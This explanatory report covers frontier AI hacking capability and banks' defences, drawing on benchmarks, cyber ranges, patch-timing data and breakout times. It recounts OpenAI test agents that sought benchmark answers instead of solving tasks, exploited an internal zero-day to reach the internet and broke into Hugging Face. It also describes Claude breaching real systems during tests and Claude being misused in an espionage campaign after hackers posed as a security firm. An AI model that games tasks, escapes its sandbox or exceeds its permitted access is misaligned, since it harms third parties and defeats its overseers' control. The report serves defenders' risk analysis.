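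Hacking suits AI models unusually well, as Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Each step of an attack produces an error message, a log or a password, which the model can use to check whether the step worked and correct itself without human help. Defenders can use AI in the same way, but they have to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Cheaper tools may therefore help attackers more, even if both sides adopt them equally fast.

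### What Project Glasswing gave its members

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws before attackers could use them. *When machines attack*, a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), lists JPMorgan Chase among the first partners, along with technology companies such as Microsoft, Google and Apple. More than 50 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including the payment network Swift.

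Members could run the model on their own code and on the open-source software they depend on. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in credits for this, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs, some 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at the time) did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

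The programme's main benefit to members was time, but they got less than Anthropic had expected. Anthropic estimated that rivals would need six to 18 months to build a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days after the Mythos announcement, and GPT-5.5 performed nearly as well as Mythos Preview in the first British government tests.

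Rob Thomas of IBM, which was not a member, objected to the restriction itself, arguing that security improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment. That argument is stronger for ordinary software, where publishing the code helps people repair it, than for a model that writes exploits, because publishing the model also gives criminals the exploits.

### Tests of single skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures individual skills with *capture-the-flag* exercises. Its staff plant a weakness in a computer system and hide a piece of text, the flag, behind it. The model must find and exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag. The 95 tasks span four difficulty levels, and the hardest are meant for people with at least ten years' experience in security.

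No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In a later AISI comparison, Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, a gap too small to establish which model is better.

These exercises test skills familiar to a bank's security staff, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. But an intruder also has to choose a target, combine many such steps and avoid being noticed, which the exercises don't test.

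### A simulated intrusion in 32 steps

AISI therefore also uses *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks. The best known, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four parts. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal passwords, move between machines and copy data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

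AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it. The version that Glasswing members received completed the attack in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The newer Mythos Preview also completed three of ten attempts on a second range, where the target is the control system of a simulated power plant.

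Ten attempts is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three times or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six times or more about as often. The results are therefore weak evidence that one model is twice as reliable as the other, though they are good evidence that both can complete the attack.

The range is also easier to attack than a real bank's network. It has no staff watching for intruders and no software to stop them, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. It has fewer machines and users than a real company, and its designers made sure that a route to the data existed. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

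This test is now nearly too easy for newer models. By August 2026, five publicly released models had completed it. The best two had completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in one of ten, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the American government's counterpart to AISI.) The strongest American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps.

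### Turning known flaws into exploits

ExploitGym, a benchmark published in 2026, uses 898 real vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system, a browser component and other programs. The model being tested receives a description of one flaw and has to write an exploit that lets it run its own code on the target. It proves that the exploit works by reading a secret piece of text. A second model then checks that the exploit used the described flaw rather than another.

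Some of the flaws may be impossible to use in this way. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's creators estimate that 60–70% are usable, so the last column of the table uses 65%, or about 584 flaws, as the maximum.

| Model | Working exploits | Share of all 898 | Share of about 584 usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6% | 9% |
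| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 2% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1% | 2% |

Mythos Preview produced more than ten times as many exploits as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. This matters most to a bank after a flaw is disclosed and before the bank installs the patch. However, the benchmark turns off standard protections that make such exploits harder to write, so the figures overstate what the models could do against a properly configured computer.

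A smaller benchmark, ExploitBench, leaves those protections on. It uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. In the joint British and American assessment, the strongest models were able to run their own code by exploiting an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Anthropic has since released stronger models. It reported in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model equalled or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests and clearly outperformed Claude Opus 5 on both exploit benchmarks. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better still at finding flaws. The best models can therefore now do at least as well as the spring figures show.

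### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

Some critics accused Anthropic of spreading fear to draw attention to its products. Crisanto and colleagues cite a count in which Anthropic reportedly used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026 and OpenAI 30 times. The count is weak evidence of exaggeration, because a company that believed its model was dangerous would also mention risk often.

Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about two abilities that the announcement had combined. One is developing an exploit for a known flaw. Epoch AI merged about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure this ability, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results for the early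 version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI could not tell how large the advance was in the other ability, finding flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for far more searching than before, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

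The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided the best evidence for the sceptics. They had already checked their code with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools.

A bank's internal software is usually audited less heavily than curl, which is among the most heavily audited programs. A bank that has never searched its old code with any AI model can probably find many flaws with an older, cheaper one, without waiting for access to the newest. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's clearest advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. Both save time for the staff who check each report.

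### How fast the ability grows and spreads

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

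Over a year, a 16-minute limit grows to about 45 minutes if it doubles every eight months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and AISI couldn't say whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

The suite's longest tasks are also no longer hard enough to measure the best models. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Lyptus Research, which used ten security experts for comparison, estimated that the limit has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Its estimate used a 50% success rate instead of 80%, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable, but both imply that the limit grows at least fourfold in a year.

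Restricting a model delays criminals' access to this ability only if they can't get an equivalent elsewhere. Anyone can download an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best restricted-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

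That lag has held roughly steady while the models have improved. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights Moonshot AI had published in November. The model matched Mythos 5, released in June, on three new ranges with better security. These ranges have basic defences such as real-time antivirus software, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed one range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 completed it in two, but neither model completed the hardest range.

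Since Mythos 5 is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview, criminals could probably download something close to Mythos Preview about seven months after Anthropic withheld it in April. A bank with early access to a frontier model should plan on having roughly that long to use it before attackers have a comparable one.

### What an attack costs

A complete attack uses about 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that this would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with GPT-5.5, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models.

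AISI's own costs were lower. A run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Part of the difference may be because AI companies usually charge much less for text a model has already processed, and an agent reprocesses its earlier work at every step. Either way, the cost is small compared with what a successful attacker could steal from a bank.

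Low prices let an attacker make many attempts. Suppose a cheap model succeeds in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100) and 87% for 200. By the BIS estimate, 100 attempts with a $50 to $100 model cost the same as one with Mythos Preview, which completed AISI's 32-step range 60% of the time. Under these assumptions, the attacker is about equally likely to succeed with either model for the same money.

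Real attempts are not independent, however, because the same model attacks the same bank each time. Suppose one bank in 20 has a weakness that the model can exploit in 20% of attempts, and the other 19 have none. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts against a single randomly chosen bank now have only about a 5% chance of getting in at least once, because they almost always work against a bank with the weakness but only one in 20 has it. An attacker who tries 100 different banks once each still has a 63% chance of getting into at least one, provided their weaknesses are unrelated. Cheap repeated attempts are therefore more dangerous to the banking sector as a whole than to any particular bank.

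Failed attempts can also alert the bank. If the bank has a 10% chance of noticing each failure, and shuts the attacker out once it notices one, an attacker who succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 9% chance of ever getting in, however many attempts the budget allows.

Cheap models may have less than a 1% chance of success. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the 32-step range but then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. If a model lacks the skill for step 12, running it 200 times will not help. AISI could not tell whether the models lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long task. More attempts or better supporting software might overcome the second problem.

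This protection is already weakening. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on the new ranges cost about $42. Attackers may soon have a model that is both cheap and capable.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and other evidence from real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI unintentionally provided evidence of what its models could do outside a simulation. It was testing agents on tasks based on ExploitGym, with the usual safeguards removed to measure their full ability. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks as intended.

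Crisanto and colleagues describe how the agents exploited a zero-day in one of OpenAI's internal services and reached the internet. The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the solutions, and broke into its working systems using stolen credentials and further vulnerabilities. Hugging Face reported that they gained limited access to internal data and credentials but changed nothing it offered the public. The company spotted the break-in with the help of AI, which also worked through a log of over 17,000 events within hours, a job that would normally have taken days.

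Two of the main objections to the simulated tests do not apply to the Hugging Face incident, because nobody had planted a route to the company's data and the company had people and software looking for intruders. The incident also casts some doubt on benchmark scores, because an agent that finds the answers can score highly without having the skill being tested.

But one success doesn't show how often such attacks would work, and OpenAI gave the models far more computing power and freedom than an ordinary customer would get. A large bank would also normally have more layers of security than Hugging Face between an outsider and its most important data. Crosman (2026), in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, draws a more direct lesson for banks that use agents: an agent with a harmless goal may break into something to achieve it. This is another reason for a bank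 to limit what its agents can access.

Anthropic's models have also broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as serious. Most of those records came from tasks that gave a model no reason to attack anyone, so the search doesn't show that such attacks rarely work.

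There are still few deliberate tests against defended systems. The consulting firm Booz Allen ran several models against a network with intrusion-detection sensors and judged them by the network's logs. Only Claude Mythos got from first access to full administrator control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen gave the models no supporting software, so a weaker model with good tools might have done better. In a two-week exercise on a test copy of its own research platform, AISI used several frontier models to find real faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

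Many real networks may also be no better defended than the simulated ones. Crisanto and colleagues describe how a single attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. A person directed the campaign and broke into several of the agencies by hand. Patches, new passwords or a divided network could have dealt with many of the flaws, and an attacker doesn't need a model that can defeat active defenders to break into an organisation with flaws like these.

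## Whether automated attacks outrun human defenders

In mid-September 2025, a few months before the break-ins at the Mexican agencies, Anthropic noticed another group of hackers using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, chemical manufacturers and financial institutions. This group had handed much more of its work to the AI agent than the hackers in the Mexican case had.

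### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers chose the targets and told Claude they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It relied mainly on ordinary open-source tools.

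Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People still decided when to move from searching to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. They made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, from the first scan to exploring the network it had entered. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

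At the attack's peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the error the next day. Several requests per second is still faster than anyone can type, but a bank's staff would have some time to respond to an attack that takes hours if they notice it early.

The hackers had to check Claude's results because it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries. They succeeded against only a handful of the 30 targets, and Anthropic did not report a successful break-in at a bank.

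Outside experts questioned how much of this Anthropic had proved. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have hit them. The security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt" (heise, *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*), and Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group wanted to see logs (PC Gamer, *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*).

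The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret even if Anthropic's records are accurate. Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of activity. An agent that scans thousands of addresses will account for most of the actions in any count, however important the few human decisions are. But critics have less reason to doubt that criminals use agents in real attacks, because CrowdStrike found an attacker's agent settings and session records in the South Korean case a year later.

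### The argument from speed

The argument that automated attacks outrun human defenders assumes that AI shortens the time an attack takes. Defenders depend on people to investigate, test and approve, so their response can't speed up as much. Once the attack takes less time than the response, the defenders lose. Adrian and colleagues recommend machine-speed defences for this reason.

The argument combines two races. Before a break-in, the bank tries to patch a flaw before an attacker exploits it. After a break-in, the bank tries to detect and contain the intruder before they spread to other computers. A bank can lose either race and still win the other. For example, if it patches too late but isolates the first compromised computer within ten minutes, it may lose nothing of value.

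### How soon attackers use a published flaw

Google measured an average time to exploit of 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, gives an average of minus seven days for 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). This means attackers were routinely using flaws before a patch existed.

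Patching can still protect a bank when the average is negative. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws two, five and five days after the patches come out, and a fourth 40 days before its patch. The average is minus seven days, yet the bank has at least two days to install three of the four patches. The average also leaves out the many flaws that attackers never use.

Adrian and colleagues found a similar trend in data from the website Zero Day Clock, which measures the time to exploit from public disclosure and excludes the most extreme values from its average. That time has fallen sharply since 2018, while the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure has risen.

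The decline began years before AI models could write reliable exploits, so AI can't explain all of it. CrowdStrike (2026) also noted in its August threat-hunting report that fast exploitation predates frontier models, although it expects these models to shorten the time further.

According to that report, when someone had published *proof-of-concept* code, which shows that a flaw can be used, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw between January and June 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. This figure counts attempts, so one popular flaw can account for many of them. After a researcher published code for a Linux flaw in April, for instance, about 94% of the events in the first 24 hours involved testing based on that code. A group linked to Belarus was also active within about 20 hours.

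Differences between the August report and earlier editions may not reflect a real trend, because CrowdStrike used to count only intrusions in which a person was typing commands and now also counts automated attacks (SiliconANGLE, *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink*, 2026).

AI probably helps attackers most once a patch is out. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the stability of the EU's financial system, explains that a patch reveals which part of the program its maker changed, and therefore where the flaw was. Writing an exploit from that clue used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Frontier models can reportedly do it in much less than a day, according to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026).

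Some attackers may already have fully automated the step from patch to exploit. Commerce Security Authority's *Patch Day Is an Exploit Race* describes a Google finding about a system that went from a patch announcement to a running exploit without human involvement. This is a second-hand account of one system, so it shows at most that such automation is possible.

### How long organisations take to patch

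The best-known data on patching come from the American telecoms company Verizon, which collects incident records from almost a hundred contributors, including security firms, insurers and police forces. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, most of them from 2025. Excluding breaches caused by insiders' mistakes or misuse, attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of cases and by using stolen credentials in 13%. The mix was more even at finance and insurance firms, where vulnerabilities accounted for 22%, phishing for 20% and stolen credentials for 15%.

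Verizon also tracked fixes for vulnerabilities that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as already used by attackers. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

The 43-day figure presumably covers only the flaws that organisations fully fixed, since they left most flaws at least partly unpatched. A full fix requires a patch on every affected machine, so a bank might protect its payment servers in two days and still take six weeks by this measure because of a few old office computers.

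There is little, if any, public data on patch times at banks alone, but supervisors evidently think banks take too long to patch. The ECB told banks in May to fix flaws faster (Pape, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, 2026). British regulators published non-binding practices in November (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026).

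A bank's own patch time can also understate its risk, because attackers can steal its customers' data from a supplier. In 2025, attackers exploited an unpatched firewall at Marquis Software Solutions, a marketing and compliance supplier, and stole the data of about 824,000 customers of 80 banks and credit unions, according to American Banker's *Unpatched software is now the top way into banks* (2026).

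Banks are slow to patch their systems, according to the ESRB, partly because regulations require them to test and document changes to important systems, and customers expect payments to work all day. Banks also depend on suppliers to write patches, and some run old systems that weren't designed with modern security in mind. AI can speed up the testing, but banks would still have to wait for suppliers to release patches.

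Exploited flaws have become the most common way for attackers to break in. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers blame this more on organisations' growing inability to keep up with patching than on attackers' use of AI. The typical organisation had 50% more of the listed flaws to patch than a year before.

The number of new flaws has risen further since then. Aldasoro and colleagues counted the flaws rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity in the American government's national vulnerability database. The daily average was about seven in 2018–21, ten in 2022–25 and almost 20 between 1 April and 18 May 2026.

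A rise in the number of new critical flaws can lengthen patch times even if staff work as fast as before. Suppose one critical flaw in 20 affects software that a bank uses, and its staff can test and install four patches every five days. At ten new flaws a day, the bank has to install one patch every two days and keeps up. At 20 a day, it has to install one every day, and the backlog grows by one patch every five days. After 100 days, 20 patches are waiting, and a new one will take 25 days to reach the front of the queue.

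If the bank installs the most urgent patches first, it takes even longer to install the rest, and the ESRB warns that attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

### Whether more published flaws mean more danger

The doubling in published flaws since April may partly reflect more searching, since the flaws existed before anyone published them. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that the count also depends on how much software exists and how many people study it. After the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, the monthly number of security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold, and those fixes made the browser safer for everyone who installed them.

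But attackers can study each published fix and try to exploit the flaw before banks install it. Defenders' searches therefore reduce the number of hidden flaws in the long run but give banks more urgent work until then. The ESRB expects AI to help attackers more in the short to medium term and defenders more eventually.

*Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, argues that AI-generated reports have overwhelmed the people who check reports of new flaws, and that the backlog has forced some reporting programmes to close, including curl's. A real flaw may then go unfixed for longer because its report is buried among false alarms.

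Crisanto and colleagues cite a CrowdStrike prediction that people will find more vulnerabilities in the next six months than in the past 30 years, which would far exceed the current rate. The main public catalogue of vulnerabilities contained more than 351,000 entries in May 2026, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), so matching that total in six months would take over 1,900 new entries a day. About 21,500 catalogue numbers had been reserved for new flaws so far that year, or about 155 a day. The prediction could still come true if companies find and fix many flaws without publishing them, but outsiders could not check it.

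### A simple model of the patching race

A simple model illustrates the effect of faster exploits. Suppose that attackers who have not yet exploited a disclosed flaw have the same chance of doing so each day. The time to exploit then follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is *m* days and the bank takes *t* days to patch, the chance that the exploit comes first is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

The last column of the table adds zero-days, on the assumption that attackers exploit 30% of the flaws before disclosure.

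| Mean time to exploit | Patch time | Chance that the exploit comes first | Chance with 30% zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 days | 28% | 50% |
| 5 days | 10 days | 86% | 91% |
| 5 days | 2 days | 33% | 53% |

The risk depends only on the ratio of the patch time to the mean time to exploit. If the mean time to exploit falls from 30 days to five, the bank has to cut its patch time from ten days to 40 hours to keep the risk at 28%. However fast the bank patches, the figures in the last column stay at or above 30%.

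Faster exploits raise the risk more for banks that patch quickly than for banks that patch slowly. If the mean time to exploit were 30 days, a bank that takes 43 days to patch, the median in Verizon's data, would face an exploit before it patched in 76% of cases. If the mean fell to five days, that share would rise by about 24 percentage points, to nearly all cases. For a bank that patches in ten days, the share would rise by 58 points, because it would previously have patched first in most cases.

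The model overstates the danger because it assumes that attackers eventually exploit every flaw. In the middle row, the exploit comes first for 86% of flaws, so a bank that has to patch 100 flaws a year would be exposed to 86 exploited flaws. If attackers use only one flaw in 20, that number falls to about four. Even those would not necessarily be breaches, because the exploit "comes first" when anyone uses the flaw anywhere in the world. That attacker may never try this bank or may fail to get past its other controls.

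Assuming a constant daily chance of attack probably overstates the benefit of fast patching. When someone publishes demonstration code, attacks cluster in the first two days, so a bank that patches in two days can still be exposed for most of the dangerous period. A bank can reduce the risk during those days by disconnecting the vulnerable system or blocking outside access to it until the patch is ready.

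### From the first compromised computer to the next

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest was 27 seconds. Crisanto and colleagues describe the average as a 65% increase in speed over the previous year, which implies an earlier average of about 48 minutes. CrowdStrike sells software and services for detecting intruders, so it has a commercial interest in alarming figures, but it also sees far more intrusions than most organisations do.

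The 29-minute average covers only intruders who reached a second machine. It excludes anyone the bank locked out before then, so it is a good guide to how fast successful intruders move but doesn't show how many succeed.

Kutscher gives an even shorter time for a different step. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand over their access to others, who may lock the victim's files and demand a ransom. The median time between the break-in and this hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so the two groups no longer have to arrange each hand-over separately. Better organisation and ordinary automation can explain this fall even if the attackers used no language models.

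Breakout time matters only if the bank has noticed the break-in. In the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median *dwell time*, from the start of an intrusion to its detection, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Fourteen days is nearly 700 times the average breakout time of 29 minutes. A victim that takes two weeks to notice an intruder would be no better off if the breakout took 48 minutes.

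Mandiant's cases are probably worse than average, because companies call in outside investigators mainly for serious intrusions. In its data, victims detected 52% of intrusions themselves, an improvement from 43% in 2024, and learned of the rest from someone else.

A bank with good alarms can still lose time to its own procedures. Suppose an intruder takes over an employee's laptop at three in the morning. The alarm sounds after five minutes, the analyst on duty opens it ten minutes later, and the investigation takes 15 minutes. Reaching a manager who can authorise disconnecting the laptop takes another 20. The whole response takes 50 minutes, but an average intruder has moved on to another machine after 29. If the analyst may disconnect an ordinary laptop without asking, the response takes 30 minutes, which is still a minute too long. If software disconnects the laptop as soon as the alarm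 sounds, the intruder has only five minutes.

Attackers don't always need to move between machines. In one case from CrowdStrike's August report, a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, because the data were in online services that the account already had access to. As in the South Korean thefts, separating internal networks doesn't help against this kind of attack, and an analyst who takes ten minutes to open an alarm is too late to prevent the theft.

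### What still happens at a human pace

Crisanto and colleagues point out that attackers have to select suitable targets, keep their access and avoid detection, as well as find and exploit a flaw. They also note that weak authentication and known, unpatched flaws remain the leading causes of breaches.

So far, most criminals seem to use AI for well-known techniques. Verizon studied attackers' use of AI to develop malware and other tools, and found that the typical technique already appeared in 55 known malicious programs. Less than 2.5% of cases involved a technique found in only one known program or none. Developers of security software have had time to add detection for the common techniques, although detecting an attack doesn't help if nobody acts on the alarm. Kutscher likewise does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches became "the direct result of AI".

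Both findings predate Claude Mythos Preview. Kutscher's investigations date from 2025, and Verizon's records end in November 2025, so the findings are weak evidence about attacks that use the models of late 2026.

Human approvals also limit how much an attacker gains from a faster model. Suppose an attack needs three hours of AI work and five human decisions that take ten minutes each, or 230 minutes in total. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the attack takes 68 minutes rather than 23, because the decisions still take 50. The attacker could drop the approvals, but the hackers in Anthropic's case had reason to keep them while Claude was giving them made-up passwords. Attackers have less reason to keep approvals as models become more reliable. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without a person approving each step.

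Speed can also expose an attacker. Several requests per second look unusual in the records of a system that normally gets a few per minute, and Anthropic wrote that the sustained activity eventually led to the detection of the 2025 campaign. A bank can also limit how fast anyone may perform certain actions. If its login page allows 100 attempts an hour across all suspicious addresses, an attacker with 5,000 stolen passwords needs 50 hours to try them, however fast the model is.

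Spies accept this trade-off and work slowly. The median dwell time in Mandiant's espionage cases was 122 days, compared with 14 days overall. An intruder who wants to read a bank's messages for months benefits less from AI's speed than from its ability to sort through what it finds.

Stealing money involves people and institutions outside the attacker's control, such as the Portuguese bank that became suspicious of Fideuram's payments. Binance's staff had months to discover the attackers' preparations, but almost no time to stop the first large transfers.

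### Where people can still decide in time

The table compares the attackers' speed at each step with the time a person needs.

| Step | Evidence of speed | Can a person decide in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets and approving a break-in | Minutes of human review after hours of AI work in the 2025 campaign | Yes, if the bank notices the early searching |
| Using a newly published flaw | 88% of observed attempts within 48 hours of demonstration code | Yes, but testing and installing the patch may take longer |
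| Handing access to another gang | Median of 22 seconds | No |
| Moving to a second machine | Average of 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | Sometimes, if someone is on duty and may act alone |
| Stealing data through a hijacked account | Under five minutes in one case | Rarely |
| Moving stolen money | Four minutes for the first large transfers at Binance, three days for all of them at Fideuram | Only if the bank holds the payment |

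The claim that automated attacks outrun human defenders is therefore strongest for the first minutes after a break-in. Nobody can review a 27-second breakout while it happens, so the bank has to set rules beforehand for which machines and accounts its software may cut off without human approval, and accept that it will sometimes cut off the wrong ones.

People can usually decide within hours what to do about a dangerous software flaw. The delays in patching come later, from testing, scarce staff and suppliers, and a bank can reduce them without letting a machine make the decision. A bank also partly controls the pace of payments, because it can hold a large transfer until an employee has checked it.

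## Automated defence and rushed patching in banks

Software that automatically isolates computers will also cut off employees who have done nothing wrong, so a bank has to keep such mistakes rare enough to tolerate. Fast patching carries a similar risk, because a hurried fix may stop the payments it was meant to protect.

### What machine learning does for a security team

A large bank's computers record far more logins, program starts and connections to other machines than people can read. Machine learning helps the security team in four ways. One model learns how each account usually behaves and flags unusual activity, such as a payroll clerk who normally opens 40 files a day copying 9,000 at night. Another ranks the alerts so that analysts can start with the most suspicious. A language model then reads the records behind an alert and summarises what happened, when and on which machines.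 Finally, software can isolate a machine from the network or suspend an account. Errors in this last step do the most harm because it is the only one that interrupts anyone's work.

The company Hugging Face gave an unusually detailed account of these methods after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a language model sorted the company's security records and how several signals together revealed the break-in. AI agents analysed the 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys.

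The comparison with days is based on Hugging Face's own estimate. The intruder had moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that getting a person to respond had been a weak point.

The company first tried leading commercial models for this work, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the exposed credentials in-house. A bank could avoid the same delay by choosing and testing such a model before it needs one.

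An AI attacker can also leave misleading evidence. In *SEC536*, a page from the security training organisation SANS, a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident warns that such an attacker fabricates large amounts of evidence "without meaning to". The co-author recommends rebuilding machines from clean copies rather than trying to reconstruct an attack that a model may have partly invented.

### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

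Suppose a bank records a million events a day, of which ten are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alarm, checking them all takes 168 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people. For half the alarms to be real, the bank would need a detector that wrongly flags only 0.001% of harmless events.

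If the bank automatically blocks the account or server behind every alarm, it will block up to 1,000 legitimate accounts and servers a day. Even if only two of them are payment servers, the bank will interrupt its own payments twice a day. An attacker who learned what sets off the alarm could also use it to make the bank block its own customers.

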